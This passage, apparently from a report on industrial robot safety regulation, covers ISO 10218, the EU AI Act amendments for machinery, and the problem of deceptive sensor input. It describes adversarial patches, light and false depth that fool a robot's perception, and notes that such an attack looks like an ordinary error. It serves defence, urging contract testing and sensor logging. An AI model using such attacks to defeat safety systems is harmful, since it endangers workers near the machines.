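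The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, covers the robot itself in *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) and its installation and use in *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025). The 2025 edition of Part 1 added cybersecurity, but only as far as it affects safety. ELE Times, a trade magazine, reports that the new edition requires a cybersecurity risk assessment and refers to a specification on security for machine control systems. The foreword, introduction and list of contents of Part 1 don't mention deceptive sensor input. A buyer should therefore ask whether the supplier's risk assessment covers patches, light and false depth, rather than accept a certificate as proof that it does.

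Article 15 of the EU's AI Act lists adversarial examples among the attacks that makers of high-risk AI systems must address where appropriate. But an amending law has taken machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk rules. That law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply from 2 August 2028, according to the UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026). They will cover only AI that affects safety, and only in listed machines for which the Regulation provides outside assessment. The department expects few current machines to qualify.

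Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object on behalf of trade unions that this leaves workers without specific AI safeguards in the meantime. The amending law also postponed the high-risk duties for other AI systems, so the change for machinery isn't the only cause of the delay. Either way, the buyer of a robot in 2027 has to put tests against deceptive input into the contract.

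### Attacks on robots at work

Xie and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues attacked commercial drones and cars in experiments, so their results show what is possible but not how often anyone attacks a working robot. The draft of EN 50742 similarly states that the probability of digital attacks can't be predicted and that only their effect on safety can be assessed. A tester should likewise assume that the attack happens and assess the harm that follows.

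A lack of reported incidents would prove little, because the error caused by a successful patch looks like an ordinary mistake. Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI fails to brake for a colleague and keeps no record that would reveal the cause. The evidence that section 1.1.9 requires wouldn't help with a patch, since a patch doesn't change the software. The operator should therefore have the robot save its raw pictures, depth images and joint readings from the half minute before every collision, wrong pick and unexplained stop. Somebody should then check the shelf for a patch before clearing it.
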